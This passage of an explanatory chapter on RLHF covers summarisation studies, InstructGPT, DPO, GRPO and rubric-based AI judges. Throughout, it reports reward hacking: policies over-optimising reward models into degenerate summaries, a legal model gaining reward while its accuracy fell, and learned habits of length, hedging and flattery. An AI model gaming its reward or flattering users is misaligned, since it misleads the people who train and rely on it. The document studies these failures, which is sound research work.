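In the main test, labelers compared each model's summary with the one written by the post's author. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model, 43% for a supervised model ten times its size, and about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model.

Some of this advantage came from length. The RLHF models had learned to write summaries near the length limit, and a longer summary can include more of the story. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted labelers' choices from which models had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted win rate for summaries of equal length. With this correction, the larger model's win rate fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about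 a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

The correction is rough because it assumes that extra length helps equally on every post. It probably also removes some real merit, since the extra words may have carried information readers wanted. Even so, labelers preferred the RLHF model to the supervised one at every summary length examined.

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The RLHF models scored higher than the supervised ones on all four, with the largest gap in coverage. Every model scored high on coherence, which left little room to improve. Labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries, compared with 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size and 23% of those written by Reddit users.

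One post shows how the ratings worked. A woman with two jobs had forgotten to give one boss her schedule from the other, so she had no shifts that week.

| Summary | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the post's author | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 6.7-billion RLHF model | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 6.7-billion supervised model | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Title of the post | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

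The supervised model wrote that the poster's boss had scheduled her for the wrong week. The instructions capped the accuracy rating at 5 if a summary included even a minor statement that wasn't in the post. The post's title ("Screwed up with boss... what should I do?") is accurate and coherent but almost useless as a summary, so a model could score well on accuracy and coherence by writing very little.

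### News articles

The researchers then gave the Reddit-trained models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training.

| Summary | Average length in characters | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7-billion model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7-billion model, RLHF on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7-billion model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human reference | 314 | 5.54 |
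| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The RLHF model scored nearly as well as a model trained on news, though its summaries were only slightly more than half as long. Its longer summaries tended to score higher, by 0.87 points per 100 characters. This is good evidence that the model had learned something from the comparisons about summaries in general, not only about summaries of relationship posts.

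Labelers still strongly preferred the article's first three sentences. Stiennon and colleagues checked whether this was a mistake and mostly agreed with the labelers. They examined the 20 cases, out of 143, in which labelers had preferred the opening sentences to the human summary by three points or more. Thirteen of the human summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article, probably because the news sites wrote these "highlights" for readers who had already seen the headline. The 2019 labelers, who preferred copied text on the same collection of articles, may also have had better reasons than the researchers who hired them thought.

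The larger RLHF model copied slightly less than its supervised counterpart. Its summaries shared 46% of their word pairs with the post, compared with 49% for the supervised model, so copying does not explain the new results.

### What the reward model learned

A reward model can predict labelers' choices for bad reasons, so the researchers built tests in which they already knew which summary was better. In one test, they reversed the roles of the people in a summary. The larger reward model gave the original the higher score 97.2% of the time. The two versions use nearly the same words, so the model must have been sensitive to who did what.

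In another test, labelers improved existing summaries with as few changes as possible. The reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. The model did as well as people on edits that lengthened the summary, but when edits shortened it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

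The researchers also took human summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end of each. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the question about two-thirds of the time. Most of its training posts asked for advice, so the question had probably been a useful sign of a good summary. The larger model usually avoided this mistake, but in about four cases in ten it scored a post's title higher when the title appeared twice.

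Doubling the number of training comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

Better summaries were also harder to tell apart, so each new comparison gave less information about what to improve. The larger reward model agreed with labelers 69.7% of the time on pairs from the larger supervised model, but only 62.3% of the time on pairs from the larger RLHF model. Labelers agreed with each other on only about 60% of those RLHF pairs.

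### A learned score against word overlap

Before RLHF, researchers usually scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. When it counts single words, ROUGE penalises a harmless synonym as much as a wrong date, a weakness it shares with the imitation objective.

ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the supervised models and about 50% of pairs from the RLHF model, which is no better than chance. Stiennon and colleagues also optimised summaries for ROUGE using best-of-n sampling, in which the supervised model writes n summaries, up to 2,048 in their tests, and the highest-scoring one is kept. This requires no further training of the supervised model. Quality peaked at a smaller n, and at a much lower level, when they selected summaries by ROUGE than when they used a reward model.

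Word overlap works better when the reference answers are good. *BLEUBERI* (2025) found that, with high-quality references, BLEU, a string-matching score similar to ROUGE, agreed with people's preferences on general instructions about as well as strong reward models did. Models trained with BLEU as the reward were competitive with models trained using a reward model, including in a human evaluation. ROUGE may therefore have failed on Reddit partly because the references were often poor. But any such score needs a reference answer and gives lower marks to good answers that differ from it, which is a serious problem for jokes and stories because many quite different texts could succeed.

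### Pushing too hard on the reward model

To test how far a reward model could be trusted, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and had labelers compare the resulting summaries with the human ones. Light training improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. With more training, the predicted quality kept rising, but labelers' actual preference levelled off and then fell, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human judgment.

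The most heavily trained policy had moved 250 nats from the reference model, compared with 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy. Given a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, it began:

> 28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons

Its other summaries follow almost the same pattern whatever the subject. Somebody stubbornly does something despite a "reasonable compromise offer", with two kinds of negative effects, and many end with "pls halp". The summaries reflect the rough gist of each post. Their length, heavy detail and frequent closing pleas for advice fit the faults that the researchers' tests had found in the reward models.

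Hugging Face saw the same failure when it reproduced the Reddit work in 2024. Two of its one-billion-parameter policies drifted about 50 and 85 nats from their starting point and earned higher rewards, partly by running words together without spaces. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model used as the judge, preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. Hugging Face still reproduced the main result well, as the same judge preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries nearly 80% of the time.

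### The scaling laws of 2022

Measuring such a curve in detail with human labelers is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. The researchers used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer inexpensively, they could track the true reward as it rose and then fell.

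They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The average gold score, relative to the initial policy, then fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the results separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. At first the α term dominates and the gold score rises, but the β term grows faster and eventually makes the score fall. For best-of-n, the score peaks at α²/4β, when d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning, it peaks when d = exp(α/β − 1).

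Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as illustrative values for best-of-n.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a worse result than picking the best of ten. Gao and colleagues chose the real formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

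Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose a proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, both following a normal distribution, and noise makes up a fifth of the proxy's variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores partly selects for high noise, so only four-fifths of the apparent gain is real. This lowers α, but it can never make the gold score fall. For that, the proxy must have a more serious error, such as relying on a rule that worked on the training answers but fails beyond them. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They attribute β mostly to such errors, and β shrank steadily as the proxies grew.

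More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given distance but not the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

A high score from the gold model does not guarantee a good answer, as a riddle from the study shows. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the policy gave ten answers, of which the proxy preferred "A sponge". Among 100 answers, the proxy preferred a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. Among 30,000, it preferred an explanation of potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge, so the potholes are the better answer by the experiment's standard. The laws describe how far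 a proxy drifts from the model that labelled its data. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not measure a second gap, between what labellers choose and what people want.

### Later tests of the laws

Researchers have since explained part of the formula and found limits to it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, a question the 2022 laws left open. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under this assumption, a policy that moves at most K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), which explains why the gain at first rises in proportion to d.

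The data impose a second ceiling. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers and reveals nothing about the others, and the best of N normal draws lies at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. Putting the two together gives

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, more comparisons do not raise the ceiling. When the logarithm is smaller, further optimisation cannot raise it and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes data a weak remedy: leaving the constants aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 41%.

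Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the main experiment, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, but the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than for this exact curve. They have not yet tested it with human labelers or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

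*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the square-root rule with an exact one for the best policy under a KL penalty. The gain in the reward being optimised equals the penalty's weight times the sum of the KL divergences between the policy and the reference model in both directions. The paper also proves that the gap between optimising a proxy and optimising the gold reward depends on the proxy's mean squared error and on how small the penalty's weight is. The proof assumes that a proxy's errors average out to zero, which isn't true if the proxy consistently favours long summaries.

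The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons, so that the reward model can learn from answers it scored too highly. Under simplifying assumptions, the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning predicts that splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, but going from three to four would add only 0.29βd. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models and a gold reward model, and found a similar pattern in which over-optimisation shrank each round and most of the improvement came in the first three. A little over-optimisation remained with every method they tried. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked far better than using only the newest. Combining several reward models is another partial remedy, and *Reward Model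 Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested it in the same kind of synthetic setting.

The effect of the policy's own size is less certain. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this finding rests on only two sizes, and cites a result in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion when trained directly on comparisons. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation still occurs without a separate reward model, because the reward implied by direct training also departs from what people want as the policy moves further from its starting point.

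In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning problems came to sound more like a lawyer while its answers became less accurate. Over the first 45 training steps measured, its reward rose but its accuracy on unseen questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33. By the end it used more citations and legal jargon, and it scored close to the maximum for looking like a lawyer's work. The researchers could detect the failure because the questions had right answers.

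### What the comparison with imitation leaves open

The 2020 study showed that people preferred RLHF summaries to those of much larger models trained by imitation, and that length did not explain most of the difference. It did not show that comparisons are a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations. The comparisons took trained labelers thousands of hours, while the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and without pay. A model that perfectly reproduced the full range of those summaries would be preferred to them half the time, so the large supervised model, at 43%, was already close to the limit of imitating this data.

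A fair test would have required paying the same labelers to write excellent summaries for the same number of hours. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say it would have cost too much. Training was also expensive. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, or ten days on 32 graphics processors.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, come close to running the missing test. They divided a fixed number of training examples between demonstrations and comparisons, on tasks that included summarising the same Reddit data. Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. With more examples, it was better to use mostly comparisons, though nearly always after some supervised fine-tuning. For summaries, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

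This supports the 2020 approach, with reservations. Raghavendra and colleagues trained directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or PPO, and used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to judge the summaries. Their demonstrations were also written by the Reddit users themselves, so nobody has yet shown how the best summaries trained labelers could write would have compared.

Stiennon and colleagues expected the method to extend to any task in which people can compare samples, including dialogue and music. Summaries are a favourable case because labelers can check them against the post. The labelers' instructions listed six qualities in rough order of weight, starting with how well the summary represents the post, then clarity and accuracy, and ending with how well it matches the post's style. The study therefore provides much better evidence about content than about style.

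Checking summaries against the post did not always settle which was better. A woman whose mother had left when she was 14 wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, and that her bridesmaids were hard to organise. One summary mentioned both worries but wrongly said that she was having doubts about trying on dresses. The other said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labelers chose the first and three the second. Reading the post is enough to find the error in the first summary, but deciding whether it matters more than the omission in the second takes judgement.

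## InstructGPT in 2022 and what became of its recipe

After using RLHF to train models on summaries, OpenAI applied it to whatever its customers typed, from requests for baby names to questions about code. The result was InstructGPT, a family of models built from GPT-3 in 2022 through supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO.

GPT-3 continued text, so it often extended a request instead of answering it. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT wrote about a lost, exhausted frog that jumps into a time machine and comes out on a starry night. The researchers chose this prompt to show the difference, but they did not hand-pick the answers.

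### The labelers and their prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test that measured how well they spotted sensitive text, how often their rankings matched the researchers' and how well they answered delicate prompts.

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers tried out OpenAI's models and saw a notice that their text might be used to train later ones. The labelers had to write the first prompts themselves, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one user and tested the models on prompts from users whose text was not used in training.

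| Stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The example answers were short. Half of the answers to the labelers' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, and three-quarters had 41 or fewer. Supervised fine-tuning therefore included few demonstrations of extended writing, and InstructGPT's ability to tell stories probably came from pretraining and the rankings.

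The fine-tuning also showed again that the imitation objective tracks quality only loosely. After one pass through the examples, the model started getting worse at predicting examples it had not seen. The researchers trained it for 16 passes anyway, because the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving.

### Ranking up to nine answers at once

Labelers first rated each answer separately, then ranked all the answers to a prompt, with ties allowed. Reading a prompt takes time, and a ranking yields more comparisons from each reading than a single choice does. Four answers give 6 pairs, and nine give 9 × 8 / 2 = 36.

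Those 36 pairs are not independent, because once a labeler has ranked nine answers, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each answer could appear in as many as eight separate updates. The reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. It learned the particular answers at the expense of what made them better or worse.

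The remedy was to process all the pairs from one prompt together, with the loss

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum over pairs of log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The reward model now processed each of the nine answers once, instead of once for every pair it appeared in. Its predictions on unseen comparisons improved a good deal. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs also kept a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The researchers dropped ties, so a pair of stories that a labeler found equally good in different ways added nothing to the training.

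A single reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers of all the policies, which had 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. A larger reward model might have predicted labelers' choices better, but training one was less stable. PPO would also have needed much more compute, because the value function starts as a copy of the reward model.

### The alignment tax and the pretraining term

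The first models trained with PPO did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of other abilities that comes from training a model to do what people ask. They worried that a large loss would tempt developers to use models without such training.

To reduce it, they added a third term to the objective:

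objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z)

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the policy's answers y, with the fine-tuned model π_SFT as the reference model. The second is over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data. The added term is the ordinary pretraining objective, so the model continues training to predict web text while it learns to score well with the reward model. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy generated.

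The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

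The repair was incomplete. Without worked examples in the prompt, the final model still scored below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 (59.9 against 64.3) and DROP (15.2 against 27.5).

In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a KL penalty at a hundred times the usual weight did not restore the lost scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. The penalty also ties the policy to an earlier model, but it compares the two only on answers to customers' prompts. A likely reason it failed is that it therefore doesn't directly restrain how the policy does other tasks, such as translating a French news article. A small penalty was still useful. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with the penalty's weight, β, at 0 or at 2, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02.

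### What labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

Some of that lead came from GPT-3's tendency to continue text, which a user can partly correct by putting a few examples of good behaviour before the request. Two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to find the best such opening. The winning text improved GPT-3's results, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred InstructGPT on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which might be expected to favour GPT-3.

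InstructGPT beat the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time, so the rankings and PPO added a good deal to what the demonstrations had taught. For the largest model, PPO took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second).

InstructGPT's gains over GPT-3 were uneven on fabrication, toxicity and bias. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote more of it than GPT-3 did. These toxicity results suggest that InstructGPT had become better at following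 instructions, including harmful ones. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

The researchers also checked whether they had fitted InstructGPT only to the tastes of their original labelers. They hired more labelers from the same companies, without the screening test, and did not train on their judgments. The new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones.

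As a second check, the researchers divided the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the unseen group with 69.6% accuracy. Two training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, so the reward models could predict a new labeler's choice nearly as well as another labeler could.

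That is good evidence against overfitting to individual labelers, but weaker evidence about readers in general, because every group was recruited the same way and worked from the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues themselves ask whom the model is aligned to. The agreement rate is also an average over all kinds of prompts, so it could be much the same if labelers agreed 85% of the time on factual questions and 60% on poems.

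### A writing tool without a measure of writing

Most of the requests were for writing or ideas. In the reward model's data, 45.6% of prompts were requests for generated text, 11.2% for brainstorming and 4.2% for summaries. The researchers illustrated typical requests with examples such as a Facebook advert, rap lyrics based on a news article, and a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home.

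Labelers rated each answer from 1 to 7 overall and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it followed the instruction, met any stated constraint, made things up, contained sexual or violent content, gave harmful advice or expressed an opinion. No question covered originality, humour or style. If a prompt called for a story in which a bear meets a seal, a labeler could record that the two never met, but could show that the story was dull or delightful only through the overall rating and the ranking.

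Labelers in the final evaluation had instructions to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This is a sensible test for an email reply, but for rap lyrics it probably favours competent and inoffensive work over anything strange. The instructions also listed clear language and the absence of rambling or repetition as signs of a helpful answer, which are virtues in most prose but describe only one kind of good writing.

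The ranking format also limited what labelers could record. A labeler with nine stories about the bear on screen could easily notice that six of them opened the same way. But a ranking only puts the stories in order, so the labeler had nowhere to note that the set as a whole lacked variety.

The KL penalty's coefficient, β, was only 0.02, so the penalty did little to preserve answers that a minority of labelers preferred. In the optimal policy, an answer that the reference model produces a thousand times less often than its rival becomes as likely as that rival if about 53 in 100 labelers prefer it.

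The 85% win rate is also weak evidence of prose quality because GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task, and a mediocre story easily beats three story assignments. The comparison with the supervised model is fairer, since both models had learned to follow instructions, but its result combines every kind of prompt. InstructGPT may well have become a better writer of fiction, though the study was not designed to test this.

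### A manner that nobody asked for

InstructGPT acquired a recognisable style, and part of it was a side effect. The researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, which they thought would probably make the pumpkin explode. GPT-3 answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT answered that the outcome was impossible to predict accurately, and listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the many factors involved. It then gave three possible results, the last of which was that the pumpkin would be obliterated.

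The InstructGPT researchers suspect that the model's hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", or candour about the limits of one's knowledge. Labelers may then have favoured hedged answers, which would have taught the reward model to score hedging highly. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the instruction and retraining, but it fits the tendency of reward models to learn whatever features go with labelers' choices. For example, "it depends" may be the best answer to a disputed medical question, but a reward model that learns from that choice can then score such phrases highly on all questions.

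InstructGPT also hedged when asked a nonsensical question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It accepted the premise, then said there were many theories and no hard scientific evidence. Ouyang and colleagues attributed the accepted premise to a lack of similar questions in training. They thought that deliberately collecting prompts that provoked hedging or the acceptance of false premises could greatly reduce both faults.

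The hedging shows that an instruction about honesty can also change a non-factual quality, the model's tone, on subjects the instruction wasn't written for. The labelers' form had no field for tone, so the ratings could not have revealed the change, which the researchers noticed by using the model.

### Direct preference optimisation

Developers still use much of the 2022 recipe. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning and then train the model on judgments of whole answers. The biggest change is in how they use those judgments in training.

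Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

so a policy implies a reward for every answer, according to how much more likely it makes that answer than the reference model does. The Z term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula and leaves a loss that a developer can apply directly to the policy:

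loss = −log σ( β log( π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the policy currently gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO is much simpler to run, but it pursues the same objective as RLHF, so a small β exaggerates majority preferences just as strongly.

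In its basic form, DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, usually written by the starting model, so it gets no feedback on the new answers the policy produces as it changes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, tested whether such feedback helps, using a simpler method that imitates only correct solutions to mathematical problems. Sampling from the current policy was about as good as sampling from the starting model early in training, and clearly better later. In 2025, Sun and van der Schaar still listed DPO beside PPO among the usual algorithms for learning from human preferences.

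### GRPO and rewards that a program can check

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped update but drops the value function. That function is typically a second network about as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in the original study, and uses their average reward as the baseline:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

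If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Lambert explains that the method saves the memory the value function would use, but usually needs many more samples per prompt. It suits a reward model trained on comparisons, because that model's scores are meaningful only relative to other answers to the same prompt.

Without a value function, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, regardless of what it contributed. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in score. Four limericks that score 2.01, 2.02, 2.02 and 2.03 receive the same advantages as the answers above, although a reader might find them equally good and the gaps might be only noise in the reward model.

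The original study of GRPO used a learned reward model. DeepSeek then applied the algorithm more widely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using it in general post-training, which DeepSeek says brought the model closer to human preferences.

GRPO became best known for its use with verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model on mathematics, programming and logic with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. It avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. A policy has much less room to exploit a check that the final number is correct. *PaperGym* (2026) calls such rewards the dominant approach to training models for reasoning.

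Rule-based rewards did not remove the need for preferences. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training added a learned preference reward for helpfulness and safety, after earlier stages had made its reasoning solid. Sun and van der Schaar observe that most tasks have no rule that can supply a reward.

### AI judges and written rubrics

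For such tasks, developers have increasingly replaced the labeler with another language model. In AI feedback, people write principles, and an instruction-following model uses them to choose between pairs of answers. These choices become training data. Anthropic's constitutional AI, from 2022, is the best-known early example. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as weak human supervision, because people write the principles but don't make the individual judgments. An AI judge is cheap and isn't affected by fatigue, but it applies its own interpretation of a word such as "witty" to every case.

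Rubrics make the instructions more specific by giving each prompt its own list of criteria. A judge model checks an answer against each criterion, and the weighted results make up the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write these lists with the help of a reference answer. Its template sorts criteria into four kinds:

- Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety.
- Important criteria cover reasoning and completeness.
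- Optional criteria cover style and extra depth.
- Pitfalls are common mistakes.

This order of priorities makes sense for questions with a right answer, but it would work badly for a wedding toast. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the couple, 3 for telling a story about them and 1 for being funny. A dull toast that names the couple and tells a story scores 8 out of 9, while a hilarious one that names them but tells no story scores 6. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because naming the couple is easy to check but has little to do with taste, and to score "is funny" the judge must still answer the same question that labelers faced in 2022.

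*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models trained on preferences apply to almost anything but can be opaque, whereas verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check. It therefore combines rubrics, an overall judgment and small pieces of code in one reward, so code can enforce a word limit while a model assesses the rest.

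*MatrixReward* (2026) shows how little human work such a system can require. One model wrote three to five weighted criteria for each of 2,560 prompts. Another judged the answers, and GRPO trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on eight answers per prompt. The tests included a writing benchmark, but the model that judged them had also supplied the training rewards. A high score could therefore reflect the judge's biases as much as better prose. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem in 2019, when labelers judged models that had been trained on those labelers' choices.

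Rubrics can also go out of date as the policy changes, like any other reward. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a move from fixed rubrics to ones a model generates for each case, including some that developers revise during training. The paper's own system trains the reward model both to write the rubric and to judge each criterion, because either step can go wrong.

### One laboratory's recipe in 2026

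*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training recipe that combines many of these changes. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models for different fields, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and then merges them into one model.

| Part of the recipe | InstructGPT, 2022 | DeepSeek-V4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are easy to check | Same reward model as for everything else | Rules and test cases |
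| Tasks that are hard to check | Human rankings | Rubrics and a small set of human annotations |
| What gives the score | A separate model that outputs one number | The policy, acting as a generative reward model |
| Baseline for the advantage | A value function | The average of a group of answers |
| Combining different abilities | One PPO run with a pretraining term | Distillation from more than ten specialists |

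Distillation trains one model to imitate the probabilities of another. In DeepSeek's version, the final model writes its own answers, and training reduces the KL divergence between its probabilities and those of the relevant specialists. InstructGPT used KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point, whereas DeepSeek uses it to bring the final model closer to the specialists.

The change most relevant to taste is that DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the policy evaluates answers itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. DeepSeek says that this makes the scoring highly robust and that a "minimal set" of varied human annotations is enough, because the model can extend them to new cases by reasoning, but it gives no figures alongside these claims. Other laboratories are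 moving in a similar direction, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* cites Xiaomi's 2026 report as one sign that such rewards matter in large-scale training.

Reasoning can plausibly help a model generalize from a few human judgments when it assesses whether an essay answers its critics or a plan omits a step. It is less clear what the model would reason from when assessing whether a joke is funny. With few human reactions to learn from, its standard must come largely from pretraining and from the people who wrote the rubrics. Using one model as both writer and judge adds a risk, since a model that overrates a stale joke when writing it may overrate it again when grading it.

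## Length and flattery: what training on approval also teaches

InstructGPT probably learned to hedge because its labelers rewarded hedging, although nobody meant to teach it that. Chat models have since learned, in much the same way, the more noticeable habits of writing long, heavily formatted answers and flattering their users.

### A reward for length alone

In 2020, length had accounted for about a third of the larger summarisation model's lead over imitation. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the success of RLHF on open-ended questions it could explain. They used PPO to train a small Llama model from Meta on three sets of comparisons, which came from human judgments, from upvotes on a technical forum, and from a language model told to write better and worse replies. They then repeated the training with a reward that ignored what the answer said:

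reward = 1 − | length / target length − 1 |

This reward is highest when an answer is exactly the target length, which is between 120 and 250 tokens. The table gives win rates against the supervised model, as judged by language models rather than people.

| Source of comparisons | Tokens before and after ordinary PPO | Win rate, ordinary PPO | Win rate, length reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments of answers to general questions | 100 → 230 | 58% | 56% |
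| Upvotes on technical answers | 203 → 257 | 58% | 59% |
| Model-written conversations | 59 → 94 | 63% | 64% |

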